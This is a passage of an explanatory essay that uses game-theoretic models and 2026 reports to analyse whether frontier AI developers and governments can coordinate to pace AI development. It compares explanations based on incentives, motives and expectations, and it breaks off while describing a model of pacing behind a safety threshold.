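# Can AI developers and states coordinate, and how much depends on institutions rather than people?

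## What has to be coordinated, and two explanations of failure

Coordination on artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt by the companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that could regulate them, to keep to common limits on how fast and how carefully AI is developed. In 2026 the heads of several leading companies said publicly that development should slow down, while their companies kept competing. Their usual explanation is that a rival will overtake any company that slows down alone. They fear racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible at the expense of safety.

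The remedy depends on whether that explanation is right. If competition pushes decent people into a race, they need better rules. But if leaders race because they want to win, or because they think the worst of each other, better rules may help less, and somebody still has to want the rules enough to adopt them.

### Who would have to agree, and on what

The companies at issue are frontier developers, the few that train AI models at or near the most capable level. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, all American or American-owned. When the industry's leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) covered "the four biggest AI labs" using statements from a single Saturday.

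The United States and China matter most. Dean Ball of OpenAI, quoted in the blogger thezvi's post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks an agreement could begin with just those two. Others think one may be enough. mtslive, in *America First*, starts from the claim that only one country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could slow down by itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. American developers and officials often fear that slowing down alone would instead give China the lead.

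Chip suppliers are also involved, because training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and a few firms, above all Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, design and make most of them. Governments can therefore restrain developers abroad by restricting the chips they can buy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while seeking a safety agreement with it.

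The least demanding thing all these parties could agree to do is share safety information, for instance by telling rivals and regulators when a model has done something dangerous. Common testing is more demanding, because every developer must submit to the same checks, preferably by outsiders. Pacing is more demanding still, because developers must deliberately slow capability development so that safety work can keep up. For example, Amodei suggests a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

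Whether to pace AI development or halt it is a political dispute. A 2025 open letter, reproduced in the AI Safety Newsletter, called for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

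Some of these are harder than others. A developer gives up little by sharing an incident report, but halting would mean giving up the business it is in. Some caution may need no coordination at all if, as thezvi argues, individual companies would serve their own interests by moving resources into safety work. In that case, a company that neglects safety work is making a bad decision rather than being trapped in a race.

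### Two bakers on a Sunday

A smaller case makes the theory easier to see. Two bakers on the same street would both like to close on Sundays. If both close, their customers buy the same bread on Saturday, so neither baker loses trade and each gets a day's rest worth, say, 2. If only one opens, that baker takes trade worth 4 from the other. If both open, they divide the trade as before and neither rests, so each gets 0.

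If the other baker closes, opening brings 4 and closing brings 2. If the other baker opens, opening brings 0 and closing brings −2, because the rest is worth 2 but the loss is 4. Opening is better either way. The other baker can reason the same way, so both open and get 0, when each could have had 2 if both had closed.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, opening), whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It is the standard example of a collective action problem, in which each party does better by acting in a way that leaves them all worse off when everyone does it. Both shops opening is also an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone, though the outcome may not be good for anyone.

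Now suppose the regulars resent a baker who exploits a neighbour's day off, and punish a lone opener by taking 3 worth of trade elsewhere. They don't mind if both shops open, because neither baker has exploited the other. Opening alone now brings 1, which is less than the 2 from closing together. Closing alone still brings −2, so a baker who expects the other to open will open too. The game has become a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and defecting if the other defects. It has two equilibria, one with both shops shut and one with both open.

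Finally, suppose the town imposes a fine of 3 on any shop that opens on a Sunday. Closing is then best for each shop whether the other opens or closes, and the problem disappears.

| What the two do | No rule | Regulars punish a lone opener | Town fines every opener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both close | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First opens, second closes | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| First closes, second opens | −2 | −2 | −2 |
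| Both open | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Closing always pays |

*Payoffs to the first baker; the second baker's are the mirror image.*

The popular view is that AI developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, as in the Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of scenarios drawn from game theory, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. On that view, companies that would break an agreement on pacing might still keep one on common testing.

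### Gains, wants and expectations

The bakers' conduct depends on three things that people often confuse when they talk about an AI race. One is each party's incentives, meaning what it gains from each choice. The numbers in the table are incentives, and so is the prospect of a stock market listing. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking listings, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond that year.

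Failure can also come from what the parties want. A disposition is a lasting trait of a person or organisation, such as concern for others, trust or appetite for risk. On the street with no rule, one baker might care about the other, counting each unit the other gains as a fraction *w* of a unit of their own. If the other closes, closing is then worth 2 + 2*w* to this baker and opening is worth 4 − 2*w*, so closing is better once *w* exceeds one half. The same threshold applies if the other opens, so a baker with *w* above one half closes even without a rule.

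A wish to win has the opposite effect. On the street with the resentful regulars, suppose one baker takes some pleasure in the other's losses, at a rate *v*. If the other closes, closing is worth 2 − 2*v* to this baker and opening is worth 1 + 2*v*. Once *v* passes one quarter, this baker opens even when certain that the other will stay shut, so a fairly mild wish to come out ahead turns the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

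The remaining factor is what the parties expect of each other. These expectations are second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what other people believe, want or will do. Suppose there are two ordinary self-interested bakers on the street with the regulars. If the first thinks the second will close with probability *p*, closing is worth 4*p* − 2 to her on average and opening is worth *p*, so closing is better only if *p* is above two thirds. If each puts the other's chance of closing at 60 per cent, both will open every Sunday, even though both want the day off and would gain if both took it. Such bakers are conditional cooperators, people who cooperate if others do or are expected to.

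Trust can be a disposition, such as a general readiness to rely on strangers, or a second-order belief, such as an expectation about whether a particular rival will cheat on a particular deal. Opinions about how dangerous AI is are a third kind of thing, beliefs about the world. They matter because they change what a developer thinks it stands to gain or lose.

It can be hard to tell from a statement which of these applies. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That could be a claim about incentives (whoever builds first gains power over everyone else), express a wish to win, or predict that such states would keep racing whatever they had promised. Each reading calls for a different response.

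An institution is a rule, together with any monitoring and sanctions attached to it, that changes what parties can do, what they know or what they gain. Institutions can therefore act directly on incentives and on second-order beliefs. The town's fine changes what a baker gains. A window that lets each baker see whether the other has lit the oven changes no payoffs, but on the street with the regulars it may be enough for them to coordinate.

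For AI, the equivalent of the window is verification, which means checking by inspection, measurement or disclosure that a party keeps its promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier developer with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a formal reason to want something like this. In its model of two competing firms, pacing is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its latest capabilities until release, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

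More information doesn't always help, though. In another paper, Fudenberg and Koh study a race in which a firm that stops cannot start again. They find that when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop, faster detection lets the rival respond to a stop sooner but also makes each firm more inclined to wait for the other to stop first.

### A bad structure, or a weak one

The first explanation of failure is that the structure of the situation will make even decent people race. Dasdan (2025) gives a strong version of this view in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, listing five conditions that together produce what he calls a structural tragedy. There are several independent actors; each can cooperate or defect, and its choice can harm the others; each does better by defecting, whatever the others do; all would prefer general cooperation to general defection; and nobody can easily enforce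 an agreement. Dasdan argues that AI development meets all five conditions and that only changing the structure of the competition could help.

This explanation has much in its favour. It does not assume bad motives, and it explains how people can sincerely warn against a race while taking part in it. As Dasdan recounts, the psychologist Robyn Dawes stressed that such dilemmas persist even when everyone fully understands the collective harm. The political scientist Robert Jervis made a similar point about the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten its neighbours, who arm in turn, even if all of them prefer peace. Many insiders describe their own position this way. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a statement that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

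But the argument depends on its third condition, that racing is in a developer's interest whatever the others do. If that is true, self-interested developers will race, but whether it is true is what's in dispute, and listing it as a condition doesn't settle it. The second condition is doubtful too, since a developer can choose any speed between full speed and stopping. Dasdan's paper, which is preliminary and was written with AI assistance, offers the drone war between Russia and Ukraine as empirical support, because both sides went from dozens to thousands of drones a month within two years. Two armies already at war are a poor guide to how a handful of companies under one government would behave. The political economist Elinor Ostrom, by contrast, showed that communities can manage shared resources when the group is small, its boundaries are clear, and it has monitoring and graduated sanctions.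 Frontier developers meet at least the first of these conditions, since there are few of them.

The second explanation holds that the structure is weak. Nothing obliges a developer to go at full speed, and Huamani and Chan point out that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual picture of a race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board), though it grants that the picture has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer as well, makes opponents more likely to race, and may bring smaller rewards than enthusiasts suppose. If that is right, racing isn't in the racer's interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) goes further and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

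If the structural pressure to race is weak and leaders race anyway, something else must be driving them. They may want to win, distrust each other, or have misjudged the danger. Their public statements offer some evidence of distrust. Axios read the companies' appeals of November 2026 as an admission that the builders "don't trust themselves, or each other" to control what they are making. But a journalist's reading of a public appeal is weak evidence of motive, and observers are prone to attribution error, the tendency to explain conduct by character when the situation explains it better.

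These two explanations do not cover every case. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at a middling level of danger, racing and pacing can both be equilibria between the same two profit-maximising firms. The payoffs and the firms' characters then do not determine the outcome, and much depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Although their model assumes that firms are purely self-interested, they also note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms cared about the losses to society.

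### Changing the rules, then changing the people

One way to tell the explanations apart is to change either the rules or the people and keep the other fixed. If the same bakers close once the town brings in its fine, the old rules were keeping them from closing. If kinder bakers take over on the unregulated street and close, although the previous owners opened, character explains part of the difference. In a laboratory, an experimenter can make both changes more or less cleanly. With companies and governments, one has to look for cases that come close, such as an industry before and after a regulation, or two firms in the same market under different leaders.

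The result depends on the size of the change tested. A fine of 3 transforms the bakers' street, but a fine of 0.1 does nothing, so a study of trivial fines would wrongly suggest that rules don't matter. A study of people who hardly differ from one another would wrongly suggest the same about people.

The other caution is that the effects of rules and character don't simply add up, because rules can change how much character matters. Without a rule, a baker with *w* above one half closes and a selfish one opens, so character determines what each baker does. Under the fine for every opener, kind and selfish bakers both close, and character makes no difference unless a baker strongly wants to beat the neighbour.

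People also shape institutions, because they choose the rules. Somebody has to propose the fine, and the bakers may not agree on it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb its fixed costs and small ones can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that regulation shapes incentives, but notes that Amodei is asking for it while running the company now winning the race. A leader might well ask for the same law whether sincere or calculating. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios found no new legislation and no real enforcement.

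People who support a rule may do so for different reasons, and some may hardly want it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed the employees' statement, preferring a plan to panic. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, saw the statement's main value as shared awareness that coordination is necessary. He would rather the companies design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in.

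Developers may not be free to coordinate. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back, usually for good reason, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. The present rules are themselves choices that people made earlier, with cartels in mind.

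## One-shot models: which game developers and states are playing

Ordinary businesses compete for each other's customers, but an AI developer that cuts corners to compete might also cause a disaster that harms its rivals. Whether racing is worthwhile then depends on how likely the disaster is and how bad it would be. The simplest way to analyse this is with a one-shot model, in which each party chooses once without knowing the other's choice. Real developers can react to each other, and repeated play can change the answer, but even the one-shot case leaves plenty to disagree about.

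### Racing when a disaster hits everyone

Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100. If both are careful, there is no disaster and they get 50 each. If only one races, it takes the whole prize unless there is a disaster. If both race, they split the prize unless there is a disaster. A disaster destroys the prize, and each developer loses 100, whoever caused it.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 20 per cent if one developer races and 30 per cent if both do. A lone racer can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. Its careful rival has no chance of the prize but still bears the risk, so it can expect −0.2 × 100 = −20. Two racers can each expect 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Each developer therefore does better by racing, whether its rival is careful (60 rather than 50) or races (5 rather than −20). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both developers race and get 5 each, although they would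 get 50 each if both were careful.

If the risks rise to 30 and 40 per cent, a lone racer can expect only 40, compared with 50 when both developers are careful. A developer who is sure its rival will be careful therefore does better to be careful too. Against a racer, racing is better, because it yields −10 and being careful yields −30. This is a stag hunt. If a developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 80*p* − 30 from being careful and 50*p* − 10 from racing, so being careful is the better choice only if *p* is above two thirds.

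Finally, suppose the risk is 30 per cent with one racer and 70 per cent with two. If the rival races, racing too now brings −55, which is worse than the −30 from staying out, and care is now the best choice whatever the rival does.

| What the two do | Risks of 20% and 30% | Risks of 30% and 40% | Risks of 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| First races, second is careful | 60 | 40 | 40 |
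| First is careful, second races | −20 | −30 | −30 |
| Both race | 5 | −10 | −55 |
| Kind of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Care always pays |

*Expected payoffs to the first developer. The two risks are the chance of disaster if one races and if both do.*

Which game this is depends on whether a developer does better by racing when its rival is careful, and whether it does better by racing when its rival is already racing. Against a careful rival, racing is better only if a lone racer's risk of disaster is below 25 per cent. This cut-off would fall to 5 per cent if each developer lost 900 in a disaster instead of 100. Against a rival who is already racing, the choice depends on how much risk the second racer adds, because some of the risk is there anyway. If a lone racer already creates a 30 per cent risk, joining in is better as long as the total risk stays below about 53 per cent.

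### Fines, motives and guesses in the same table

Fining anyone who races changes the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which the risks were 20 and 30 per cent. A fine above 10 makes racing against a careful rival worth less than 50, which turns the game into a stag hunt. A fine above 25 makes racing worse than taking care even if the rival races.

Between those two figures, the developers still need some trust. With a fine of 15, a developer does better by being careful only if its rival is careful with probability above two thirds; with a fine of 20, that threshold falls to one third. Strengthening the institution therefore reduces the trust developers need before it removes that need.

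These are expected fines, and actual fines may have to be much larger. A regulator that catches one racer in four must charge 60 to produce an expected fine of 15. A disaster may also leave nobody to collect the fine. If a racer pays only when no disaster happens, the two thresholds rise from 10 and 25 to 12.5 and about 36.

Dispositions can have the same effect as the fine. If each developer, like the kinder baker, gives the other's gains a weight *w*, it prefers to be careful when its rival is careful once *w* passes one seventh, and whatever its rival does once *w* passes five elevenths. In the stag hunt with risks of 30 and 40 per cent, a developer that enjoys the other's losses, with a weight above one eighth, will race even if it knows its rival will be careful.

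The outcome also depends on the developers' beliefs about the danger, which may differ. Suppose one believes the risks are 20 and 30 per cent and the other believes they are 30 and 40. The optimist races whatever the other does. The pessimist would have been careful alongside a careful rival, but anticipates this and races too, expecting to lose 10 by racing and 30 by being careful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of the same problem, which it calls the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious party decides the outcome for everybody. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

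### Enmity, numbers and too much information

Much of the later literature starts from the model in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), which first appeared as a technical report in 2013. The model replaces the choice between racing and care with a sliding scale.

Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is high, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

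A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Let one team shave a small amount ε off its safety:

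- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ.
- It might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

The teams stop cutting safety when the gain from cutting further equals the loss. If μ/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety. Otherwise they choose *s* = μ/(*en*), and the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with enmity and with the number of teams.

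In the other two cases, teams know either only their own capability or every team's. The formulas are longer but easy to put numbers into.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

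*Chance of disaster, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with μ = 2.*

In the model, two bitter rivals take full precautions when neither team's capability is known, but cause a disaster 42 per cent of the time when both capabilities are public. The danger comes from close races. When capabilities are public, a leader who is ahead by Δ can raise its safety level only to Δ/*e* before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to undercut. Teams that don't know either capability can't tell when a race is close, so they don't respond to it. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take fewer precautions to compensate.

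There are exceptions. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own strength and talent matters a lot, because weak teams take the risks and are less likely to win when there are more competitors. With μ = 5 and enmity of one half, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

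The dangerous information in the model is about capability. Nobody in the model makes promises that could be checked, so it isn't a case against verification. In practice, checking a promise may be hard to separate from revealing capability, since an inspector who confirms that a developer is pacing itself will learn how far along it is. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

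Enmity can reflect a party's situation as well as its attitude. A government that hates its rival has high enmity, but so does a calm government that expects the winner to dominate it. Armstrong and colleagues propose to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Some of these measures would change how the parties feel about each other, while others would change what the loser stands to lose. The model's result is the same either way, so it can't be used to decide which measure is more promising.

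### More firms, and promises that bind

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk of doom rises.

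Above a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has negative expected value for the firms, but they race for it anyway. Dziuda explains, in an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would strike a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Likewise, in the stag hunt above, two racers each expect to lose 10, but if one dropped out, it would expect to lose 30.

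That critical number also matters for policies that restrict chips or computing power. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, extra resources can also lower the risk, because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda therefore favours limiting the number of competitors and then giving them room to pursue both AGI and safety. This is hard to reconcile with using both antitrust law and chip controls to improve safety.

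The most hopeful result is that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too, and everyone may gain. The worked example suggests when to expect this. In the stag hunt, a developer that visibly commits to care makes care its rival's best reply, and both get 50. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races anyway, and the committed developer gets −20. Even so, the rival gains only 10 by racing against a careful developer, compared with 25 against one that races. It would still race if its only other choice were care, but a firm that can choose any speed might slow down partway.

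*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers who each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. When they race, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 per cent. When one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. Gan adds that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works and need not reinforce restraint at all.

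Gan also tries to measure two reasons why developers race: they compete for the prize, and each ignores the danger it imposes on the others. He removes the reasons one at a time, in both orders, and averages the results. He attributes 65 per cent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule to competition for the prize, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75 per cent.

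This is weaker evidence for incentives than it looks. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and assumes that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the accumulated hazard by 0.083. Impatience and disregard for others explain why a developer would refuse a reduction of up to 0.0075, and Gan sets the strength of the contest at whatever level explains the rest. If real developers hurry because their leaders love winning, or because they think the danger is far below 75 per cent, that would also be part of the remainder, which the model attributes to the prize.

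### The case against the prisoner's dilemma

People who think a race is unavoidable usually have the first column of the table in mind. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control agreement on superintelligence would be extremely unstable, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too rewarding. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models the idea formally. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Despite the title, the result is conditional. The countries are more likely to accelerate if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, and cooperation becomes more stable if it doesn't. The model also assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, which rules out a lasting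 ban. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding cumulative existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Others deny that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept two assumptions that hawks tend to make: that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states put survival first. They argue that, if so, a race would risk both war between great powers and loss of control. In their view, these dangers are so great that states face a problem of trust instead.

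The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* does the arithmetic. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing happens and everyone gets 0. A state that builds it alone gains *W* if it keeps control, and everyone loses *D* if it doesn't. With a probability *r* of losing control, building alone beats holding off only if *r* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If doom is as bad as victory is good, the cut-off is 50 per cent. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 per cent, and if 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. Above the cut-off the game is a stag hunt. (The cut-off in the worked example was 25 per cent because two careful developers there still shared the prize, which left them less to gain from racing.)

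The post replies to a commentator, Hunter Ash, whose argument remains the strongest objection. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and it can retaliate if someone else fires first. Ash argues that superintelligence is different because building it amounts to using it. If a rival builds it in secret and keeps control of it, other countries will have no means to retaliate.

The post answers this in part, since a state that thinks the technology dangerous enough has no wish to build it in secret. But the post also says that an agreement is feasible, in the game-theoretic sense, whenever the game is a stag hunt, which makes the problem sound easier than it is. In the post's payoffs, doom is nine times as bad as victory is good. At an 11 per cent risk of doom, a state should therefore hold off only if it is about 90 per cent sure that its rival will too. At a 30 per cent risk,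 being 26 per cent sure is enough. So Ash's worry about secrecy matters most when the danger is just high enough to make an agreement possible, and much less when everyone agrees that the danger is great. Inspections could give states the confidence they lack, and Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, derives conditions under which audits and sanctions would sustain cooperation in a repeated game.

*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It starts from a standard prisoner's dilemma between two states. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both hold off, they get 3 each, and if both race, they get 2 each. The paper then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because the winner might not achieve domination. Rivals could, for instance, steal its models or sabotage its data centres.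 Racing alone is now worth no more than mutual restraint, and the paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That's right, strictly speaking, but racing is still never worse in the revised table. If the rival holds off, racing and holding off score the same, but if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding off scores 0. A government with even the slightest doubt that its rival will hold off should therefore race. To make holding off the better choice, the paper proposes cooperation that brings extra benefits and, more tentatively, deterrence. Under one deterrence proposal, states would threaten to sabotage any project aimed at superintelligence. In the worked example, this threat would act like a fine collected by the rival. The paper warns that it could escalate to nuclear war and doubts that it could stop progress in algorithms for long.

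The paper does not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, because it holds that no such certainty exists. Assuming that a rival will race may cause the rival to race. This is a fair answer to fatalism, but it is a claim about how governments respond to each other, which a payoff table cannot establish.

### Could self-interest produce a moratorium?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose once between racing and pausing. If a state races and wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Pausing is slower but completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is a loss of *C* for both states. The model also includes the capability gap between the states and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

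Depending on these numbers, both states pause, both race, they face a stag hunt, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. If the states are equally matched, losing is worth nothing (*W* = 1), and uncertainty is at the lower of the levels the paper plots, its formulas give a race when *C* is below about 1.6, a stag hunt from there up to about 8.9, and a pause on both sides above that. If the loser gets 0.3 instead of nothing, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8. More uncertainty about the technology also favors a pause, because a sprint is then less likely to decide the outcome.

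The paper presents its assumption that disaster can be very harmful as a departure from Armstrong and colleagues, who never let that harm exceed the value of winning. The difference is smaller than it seems. Rescaling the payoffs so that disaster is worth 0 and victory 1 combines *W* and *C* into a single enmity parameter, *W*/(1 + *C*), so a worse disaster is equivalent to lower enmity. The main new feature is that states must choose between two fixed levels of safety, which may well be how governments see a moratorium.

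Inequality between the states causes more trouble. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both took the same precautions, and let *C* be 2. Two equal states would be in a stag hunt, but here the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races whatever the leader does, since racing is its only real chance of winning. This fits *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), in which volunteers were more inclined to take the unsafe option when they were behind. Persuading the United States to restrain itself may therefore take quite different arguments from persuading China.

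A more basic difficulty is that when both states pause in this model, the contest continues and one of them still wins superintelligence safely. This describes a slow, careful race rather than what most people mean by a moratorium, under which nobody gets superintelligence, at least for a long time. A state that thought a world without superintelligence was no better than a safe defeat would break such a moratorium unless *C* were above about 5.7. The argument for mutual caution still holds, but the argument for mutual abstention holds only if states are fairly content with the world as it is.

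### The payoffs nobody has measured

All these results depend on the payoffs, and nobody knows their values. The 15 per cent figure in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* is based on surveys of AI researchers, which the paper notes are very uncertain. Even a reliable figure wouldn't settle which game developers and states are playing, because that also depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a lone racer's risk of disaster is 15 per cent in the worked example, racing against a careful rival is the better choice only if the loss from disaster is below about 233. The paper also cites open letters, polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that states increasingly fear a loss of control. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show how large an advantage a government would give up.

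Watching the race won't reveal the payoffs either, because developers race both in a prisoner's dilemma and in a stag hunt where each expects the other to race. If a developer slows down once it is sure its rival has slowed, it was probably in a stag hunt. If it speeds ahead, either the incentives or its own motives favour racing.

The tables also treat each company and each country as a single decision-maker. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* mentions that an American administration seeks re-election every four years, which may pull it away from the country's long-term interest. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that the rapid arrival of superintelligence could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who believed that might race even when the country or company would do better to wait.

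## Models over time: when racing and restraint can each sustain themselves

Developers choose repeatedly whether to race or hold back. If one breaks a promise to hold back, its rivals may respond by racing, and that prospect can keep it honest even in a prisoner's dilemma. How well this works depends on how much the developer cares about the future, how long its cheating stays hidden, and whether the developers will face the same choice again.

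### Getting caught k rounds later

Suppose the two developers repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with risks of 20 and 30 per cent. Each gets 50 a round if both are careful, 60 if it races alone and 5 if both race. Each promises to be careful until it catches the other racing, and to race in every round after that. Game theorists call this strategy a grim trigger.

How much later rounds matter to a developer depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth to it now. A developer with a factor of 0.9 values 100 in the next round as much as 90 now. The factor can also represent the chance of another round. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* uses a game in which the factor is 0.8, because each round from the fifth on has a one-in-five chance of being the last.

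If a rival takes *k* rounds to notice, the cheat gains 10 in each of those rounds and loses 45 in every round afterwards. Added up over time, the gains are proportional to 10(1 − δ^k) and the losses to 45δ^k. Honesty therefore pays if δ^k is at least 10/55. The general condition is

δ^k ≥ (temptation − reward) / (temptation − punishment),

where the temptation is the payoff from racing alone (60), the reward is the payoff when both are careful (50), and the punishment is the payoff when both race (5).

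If a rival notices a breach after one round, even a very impatient developer would keep its word, because a discount factor of 0.18 is enough. The minimum rises to 0.65 if noticing takes four rounds and to 0.87 if it takes twelve.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) gives a general result of this kind. If every breach of a contract becomes public at the end of the episode in which it happens, both sides can sustain compliance if they are patient enough. But racing in every round is also an equilibrium, since neither developer gains by being careful alone.

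The formula makes cooperation on AI look easier than it is, because it assumes that somebody will still be able to punish a cheat. Suppose that in each round before detection there is a 20 per cent chance that the cheat's lead becomes decisive, after which the cheat keeps collecting 60 a round and nobody can stop it. With a four-round detection lag, the discount factor needed to sustain cooperation rises from 0.65 to 0.82. If the chance of a decisive lead exceeds about 35 per cent a round, cooperation can't be sustained however patient the players are.

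A disaster can end the game too, though its effect is less one-sided. The cheat escapes punishment but also loses all the rounds of mutual care it would otherwise have enjoyed. In the repeated game above, each developer loses 100 in a disaster and then plays the next round as usual. A better model needs disasters that end the game permanently.

### Pacing behind a moving safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models such disasters. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

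There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a constant or rising chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because existing models remain above the threshold until safety catches up.

A firm moving at full speed raises its own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow at α − β. If both pace, which here means moving exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but safely.

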